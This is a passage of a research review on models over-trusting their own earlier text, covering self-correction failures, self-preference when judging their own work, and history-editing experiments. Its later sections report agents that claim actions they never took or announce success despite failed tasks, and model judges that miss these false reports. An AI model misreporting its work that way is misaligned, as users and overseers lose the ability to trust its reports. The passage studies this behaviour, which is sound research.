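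A further test did measure whether the error affected the answer. On problems Qwen had previously solved, and with a neutral prompt, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own working, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from any outside source. But adding one sentence that instructed the model to treat the memory as true without checking it raised the rate for memories, one of the outside sources, from 3.3% to 70%.

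### Errors that the models made themselves

The researchers planted the errors in these tests, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to correct. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's turn instead, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected only uncorrected errors, which makes the correction rate in the model's own turn zero.

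Changing the role did not help with about nine in ten of these errors. The models probably could not solve those problems in either role. Even the successes may not show that a model noticed its mistake, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance.

These rates are far below the 87% of its own false claims that GPT-4 rejected in the tests on primes, senators and flights. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues asked directly about a single extracted claim, while Tsui's models had to find the mistake themselves and then answer the whole question. A model that noticed the wrong step but got stuck later counted as failing. GPT-4 was also much more capable, and most of its errors came from answering too early, while many of the small models' errors were in solutions that already showed their working.

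Problem difficulty explains part of the gap. One of Tsui's two sources of errors includes olympiad-level maths, and excluding those problems raises the rates in that set from 6–10% to 10–13%. The result is closer to that of Sadi and colleagues, whose models answered only 2 of 111 questions correctly when asked again.

The 64.5% figure therefore applies to errors that models can usually fix when a user makes them. It does not measure how often models leave their own mistakes uncorrected in ordinary use. There, at least for small models, the more common cause seems to be that the model cannot fix the mistake.

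### Why models continue without correcting

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after a planted error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On school maths, the correction rate rose from 18% to 80%. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised it to about 60%. The error was still in the model's own turn, so models can correct errors there.

Every answer in the test was wrong, however, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That would matter in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

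Tsui attributes this to models rarely seeing corrections during training, much as Zhang and colleagues suspected. In five collections of example answers used to train ordinary assistants, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 of them. Reasoning models write much longer texts, which must account for some of the difference.

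Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, gives more direct evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The table shows the correction rates before and after.

| Questions | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working needed | 80% → 68% | 14% → 62% | 83% → 9% |
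| School maths | 65% → 56% | 2% → 36% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder maths | 18% → 30% | 2% → 23% | 89% → 21% |

Most of the drop in the blind spot came from the model getting much better at correcting errors in its own turn. On two of the three sets, it also became worse at correcting a user's errors, which lowers the blind spot too. Over 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting errors rather than more maths.

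Tsui also looked for a cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Tsui recorded this state at the last token of each of *N* errors, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{own}} - h_i^{\text{user}}\right)$$

Subtracting *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn should make its state more like the one for a user's error. For Llama on school maths, subtracting three times *d* raised the correction rate from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The rate for errors in the user's turn was 65%, so subtracting *d* closed a little over a third of the gap. The direction calculated from school maths also worked on the other sets, except for Qwen on the easiest questions, where Qwen's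 blind spot was already small.

This shows that *d* influences correction, but *d* may represent turn position as well as role, since both changed together. When Tsui subtracted a larger multiple of *d*, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, which suggests that *d* partly represents whether it is time to reply. "Wait" barely moved the internal state along *d*, so it must work mainly in some other way.

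### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state that either grows or fades as the model writes. A matrix *J_t* describes how a small change in the state before step *t* alters the state after it. The product of these matrices, *F_T*, gives the effect over *T* steps. The spectral radius of *F_T*, *ρ*, is the factor by which the fastest-growing disturbance is multiplied each time *F_T* is applied.

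They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when *ρ* is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait", with strength *κ* between 0 and 1, triggers correction exactly when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Petrova and Vejsiu's two claims are inconsistent. For Llama 3 8B, they report a *ρ* of 1.31 and a large blind spot. The threshold is then −0.13, so even a word with no effect should be enough to trigger correction. For a reasoning model with a *ρ* of 0.81 and no predicted blind spot, the threshold is 0.10. The formula requires a stronger prompt when the blind spot is smaller. To match the "Wait" result, they use a *ρ* of 0.95, for which their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also first derives that *κ* must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above.

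A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the difference it is meant to explain. It treats a user's error as text the model reads and the model's own error as an internal disturbance. But a model reads its own earlier tokens just as it reads a user's.

The experiments do not make the theory more convincing. The paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across four text models before any intervention, but the four individual figures average about 36%. Tsui's average for 14 models is also 64.5%. Tsui's explanation, based on training data, is still better supported than the paper's theory.

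### Keeping an answer and giving way to criticism

Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model more confident, even when it has learned nothing new. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most conditions, the model also received advice presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy. This adviser was fictitious, so they could choose what it recommended.

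Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. People have a similar tendency, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias, to view an option more favourably once they have chosen it.

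The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The bias therefore depends on Gemma treating the answer as its own, which again points to over-reliance. Gemma was also not simply copying the visible answer. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one in an easy task about which of two numbers was even, Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of cases.

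Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it has confidence *p* in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy *a* recommends the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

If a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of 0.63, a fall of 0.17. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under this rule. In the example, that would leave its confidence at about 0.37, low enough for it to switch answers. Gemma gave almost the right weight to advice that agreed with its answer.

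When Gemma's initial confidence was below 0.77, it usually changed its answer after opposing advice, even if the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. When the first answer was visible, the two biases partly cancelled out, and Gemma's confidence after opposing advice was 0.09 too high on average, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden.

Models may correct a user's false sum but abandon a good answer of their own because someone disagrees, so they do not always trust themselves over others. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, kept their answers more often when they could see those answers.

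### How models judge their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software problems and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. Running the software's tests showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 saw its own fixes in a user's message in a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a failing one in 99% of comparisons. The figure fell to 89% when it rated the fixes in the same turn in which it wrote them, and to 92% when it rated them in a later turn, mainly because GPT-5 gave its failing fixes higher ratings in those two cases.

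Claude Sonnet 4 did not have this problem when GPT-5's fixes were placed in Claude's turn, and it still ranked 99% of the pairs correctly. The bias was therefore strongest for text that a model had actually written, so tests that use planted errors may understate how much models favour their own mistakes. When the code was in a user's message, stating that the model had written it made little difference. In a related test, giving Claude more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

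Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same text in different places, whereas studies of self-preference compare a model's text with text from others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as giving one's own text higher scores when people consider the texts equally good. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, points out that this is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, report another flaw in the usual tests and estimate that addressing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

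Some apparent self-preference may be a preference that models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which five models chose between texts. A model's preference for its own text exceeded the other models' preference for that text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) still reports self-preference, which a structured evaluation along several dimensions reduced by an average of 31.5%.

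Models may also resist corrections to their own work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this using instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with one edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

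Across 85 drafts by four models, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so there was no sign that models were more likely to reject edits to their own drafts. But some of the comparison models were much stricter than others, rejecting between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on whose drafts they judged. A strict comparison model could hide another model's real reluctance to correct its own draft. The study also used fairly weak models, because stronger ones make few mistakes on such simple instructions.

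This null result is compatible with a large blind spot, because models may readily accept a correction to their own work and still fail to produce one themselves. Guey and Bougault gave the model a specific correction and asked for a decision, whereas Tsui's models had to start correcting without being asked.

### Training models to correct themselves

Early attempts to have models review their own answers had mixed results. Guey and Bougault cite a 2024 survey that found no consensus that models can reliably fix their mistakes without outside help, and another 2024 paper that found unaided self-correction could make reasoning worse. Also in 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning over several turns to train models to revise their answers.

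In Tsui's tests with planted errors, reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Qwen3-32B provides the clearest comparison because its reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning off, it corrected an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89.4%, so the model evidently already had the knowledge to correct most of them. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, began 38% to 77% of its continuations with "Wait" on its own.

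A model that can correct a planted error may still judge its own work unfairly, as GPT-5's ratings of its failing code show. It may also fail to recover from its own errors in long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to recover from about a third of its errors in the desktop and browser tasks that Duan and colleagues studied.

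## What happens when the record a model rereads is removed or edited

If models give too much weight to their own earlier text, removing that text from the context should help them. Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, does this for part of an answer. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check the facts in it, answers them without seeing the draft, and revises the draft. For the question about 9677, the model would have to decide whether 13 is a factor without seeing its earlier "No". GPT-4 could do this in Zhang and colleagues' separate sessions. But the method only helps if the model knows the answer when asked separately, and the models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely did.

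### Reviewing work in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) removed the whole conversation that had produced a piece of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then planted five errors in each piece, such as making a function count Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are.

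| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session: the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session: the full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session: the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review: the full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was not significantly better than one review in the same session (*p* = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage for the new session. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The advantage in the remaining data came from a single run. The advantage is smaller than the self-correction blind spot would suggest, perhaps because Song asked the model to look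 for errors and Tsui did not.

The second review in the same session was a control for the effect of reviewing twice. It did significantly worse than the review in a new session (*p* = 0.004), and Song concludes that a second review helps only in a new session. But the reviewer in the new session had not seen the first review, so the comparison is between a first review and a second one. A model that has already listed the obvious problems may report weaker ones the second time. Song could have separated this effect from that of the new session by giving the first review to a reviewer in a new session. The reviews also differed in language, since the model reviewed in Korean in the same session and in English in the new one.

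### Dropping a model's earlier replies

Starting again is impractical in the middle of a conversation, but software can remove the model's earlier replies and keep the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models on real conversations. Each model responded to the full conversation and to a version without the earlier replies, and GPT-5 judged which response was better.

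Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the replies in full. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Replacing every reply with a placeholder lowered quality slightly, and also deleting the user's earlier messages lowered it substantially. Models could work with so little context partly because 36.4% of the users' later requests made sense on their own.

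The earlier replies in this test came from stored conversations, so a model was usually reading another model's text presented as its own. In a further test, the models wrote the earlier replies themselves, and their responses were often about as good without those replies. Similarly, *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that models looking for contradictions in a user's instructions did no better with complete replies than with replies that had the middle cut out.

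Earlier replies can also cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used the method UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label responses by GPT-5.2, and it labeled 104 of 729 (14.3%) as having this kind of carry-over, including 27 that repeated a false fact from an earlier reply.

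For the 96 responses in the three most common categories of carry-over, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 respond again. The carry-over disappeared in every case. This result was almost guaranteed, because a model cannot carry over an error that is no longer there. It also doesn't show that the new responses were any better.

One of those new responses, from GPT-5.2, contained an apology that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The researchers had inserted those replies, so the model treated supplied text as its own. This is a source error, but it is the opposite of the one that would explain snowballing, in which a model treats its own text as supplied.

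Maths problems provide better evidence of harm because they have correct answers. Huang and colleagues used school problems whose details the user reveals over several messages. Models often guess the missing details too early and then stick to their guesses. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers left out the models' earlier replies, so those replies had caused some of the errors.

### Actions that an agent reports but never took

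Most mistakes in a conversation exist only as text, but an agent also changes files, bookings and databases, and it can wrongly report having made a change. If it planned the change but never made it, its report resembles those of the people who claimed to have performed actions they had only imagined.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) define two kinds of false report in *Agent-Diff*. An action hallucination is a claim to have done something that does not appear in the record of the run. An outcome hallucination is a claim to have completed a task despite evidence to the contrary. They gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and compared the data before and after each run. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to check the records for hallucinations, and it found them in 36.8% of 3,955 runs. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for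 Llama 4 Scout. These figures include other inventions, such as features that a tool does not have, so the rate of false reports may be much lower.

In one run, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, create new ones and change their permissions. It never tried to delete the old calendar, but its final summary listed every task as complete. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to create a hub in Box (a page that groups files) and add files to it. It used the wrong commands, got empty results and noted that the only collection it could find was called "Favorites". It then reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result.

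In both runs, the plan came before the false report, which is consistent with the agent mistaking a planned action for a completed one. This is weak evidence, because the instructions told agents to reason before acting, so a plan comes before nearly everything they do. The agent may instead have reported success because completed tasks in its training text usually end with such a report. To test whether the plan causes the false report, researchers would have to remove or change the plan and see whether the agent still reports the missing action as done, which Pysklo and colleagues did not do.

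Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false reports separately from other inventions. Advani defines false success as a claim of completion that the system's state contradicts, such as when an airline's agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund but the database has no record of one. Agents running on eight models failed in 1,730 of 9,876 customer-service runs. They claimed success in 36% of those failures (about 6% of all runs) and acknowledged the problem or handed the customer over in 44%. The rest were unclear.

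The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Qwen tended to give reasons why the action should have worked and then announce that it was complete, without checking the database. This looks more like over-reliance on an argument than confusion between planning and acting. It resembles the behavior of the students who kept believing a theory about firefighters after writing an explanation for it.

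False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. The domains also differ in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

Advani also studied older models, including GPT-4o, whose agents recorded either success or failure in a database when they stopped. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. This figure excludes agents that always record success.

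Having another model read the record does not reliably expose false reports of success. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The score was the probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges treated the agents' confident closing messages as evidence of completion, so models can also give too much weight to claims of success that another model wrote.

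### Rewriting an error and adding a note

The record of a mistake can mislead an agent, but it may also be the only sign that something needs repair. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents partway through a task, changed either the record or the state of the world it described, and let another model continue.

In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal for each day, and used tools to work out the right value for each square. The researchers selected 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in the grid and prepared four versions of the record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each version for up to 24 steps. The researchers measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that held the right value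 at the end.

| Version of the record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |
| Unedited, with a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, with a note that identified the error and gave the right value | 65.8% |

The neutral note was a control for the effect of adding any message. Like the truthful note, it was a user message at the end of the record, with the same number of tokens, but it contained no guidance. The researchers also padded the unedited and rewritten records to the same length. They compared each edit with its own control and then took the difference between the two effects:

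$$(65.8 - 50.6) - (43.7 - 50.1) = 21.6$$

The 95% confidence interval for this gap, in percentage points, was 18.2 to 25.1. The neutral note had no clear effect.

Models lost 6.4 points when the record was rewritten to show the right value in place of the wrong one. If they simply copied the values they saw, this change should have helped. They may instead have used the record as a list of remaining work and skipped a square that seemed finished. But that square accounts for only 2.3 of the points lost. The other 4.1 came from squares that the edit did not mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for them.

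A control with nine conditions also supports the idea that claims of success affect where models look for remaining work. In some conditions, the researchers repaired a square in the grid. Recovery on squares they had neither repaired nor mentioned was 4.6 points higher when the claim of success was about the repaired square than when it was about a different one. However, they did not finish collecting the data, and the effect came from only one of the two squares they used.

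The truthful note and the rewritten record also differed in role, since the note was in a user message and the rewritten value was in the agent's own action. The blind spot alone would give the note an advantage. Separating the effect of truth from the effect of role would also require testing a false note from the user and a truthful correction in the agent's turn. All the records came from other models, so even the agent's "own" actions were text supplied to it.

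Much of the note's benefit came from supplying the right answer. In a separate test, a note containing only the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, compared with 16.5 points for the full note. A note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. In ordinary use, a verified answer may not be available to put in such a note.

### When the record and the world disagree

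The second experiment used simulated everyday apps and varied both the record and the apps' data. GPT-5.5 worked on a task until it first changed the data, for example by sending an email. The researchers then restored the database to its state before or after that change. They also showed either the original success message, which was true only after the change, or an error message stating that no data had changed, which was true only before it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued the tasks in a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

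| State of the database | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change had not taken effect | 28% | 45% |
| Change had taken effect | 49% | 38% |

When the change had not taken effect, the completion rate was 17 percentage points lower with the false success message than with the true failure message. With true messages, the rates were similar (45% and 49%), so the missing change did little harm when the record was accurate.

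False failure messages also caused errors. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The models did not always act as if the messages were true, though. After a false success message, they repeated the request 53% of the time, compared with 10% after a true one.

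Pakhomov and colleagues ran the experiment on six more models, for a total of eight. In seven, the effect of the success message clearly depended on the state of the database, and in six of those the result also met a stricter statistical standard. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which repeated the request in more than half of its runs whatever the message or the state of the database.

The two messages differed in content as well as in whether they were true. Only the failure message stated explicitly whether the data had changed, while some success messages included other details, such as the identifier of a sent email. These differences in content may explain part of the effect, including the duplicate rows.

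The experiments do not measure how often such problems arise in ordinary use. In the grid tasks, the agent declared the task done in 1,074 of the original runs. In 393 of these, the agent had entered a wrong value, received confirmation of the entry, and left the value in the grid. In the app tasks, all 72 successful changes in the original runs had really taken effect, so the researchers had to create the disagreement.

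### When deleting an error helps

Deleting a failed attempt from the record seems a natural remedy for agents that repeat commands that have just failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan first measured the problem in six models with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The average probability of the failed command, out of four possible commands, rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 afterwards. About 83% of this effect remained when a neutral reply replaced the error message, so the models were mostly copying the earlier command.

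Gumaan then ran the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) on 24 tasks under different conditions. Repeats are the share of its failed commands that exactly matched an earlier failed one.

| Treatment of a failed command | Repeats | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Command and error message kept | 31% | 42% |
| Both kept, with an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 24% | 58% |
| Attempt deleted | 80% | 33% |
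| Command replaced by a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Both kept, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Deletion made repetition much worse because the agent used greedy decoding. Without the failed attempt, the context was the same as before, so the most probable command was also the same. If each new attempt were an independent random draw with probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

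$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 30%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66% of the time. With greedy decoding, the second and third attempts are copies of the first, so the chance stays at 30%. Deleting a failed attempt therefore helps only if something else changes, such as the random draw or the information in the context.

Fewer repeats did not lead to more completed tasks. Only the instruction clearly raised completion, although it did not clearly reduce repetition. The model also had other problems, such as writing ordinary prose instead of a command in 18% of its actions. A larger model might benefit more from avoiding repeats, but it might also need less help to avoid them.

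Deleting a mistake is safest when the mistake exists only as text and the remaining context contains everything needed to redo the work. The UMAP setting was such a mistake, as were the wrong totals in the running-sum task, where trimming the history helped.

If an agent has sent an email, its record needs to show that, even if the email was wrong. If the software deletes that step, the agent may send the email again, much as Claude Sonnet 5 added duplicate rows after false failure messages. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote errors but did not delete them, so how much harm deletion does in such cases is unknown. A short, accurate description of the step would preserve the evidence without repeating the command. Some systems avoid the problem by restoring the record and the files to the same earlier point, but this cannot undo an email that someone has read.
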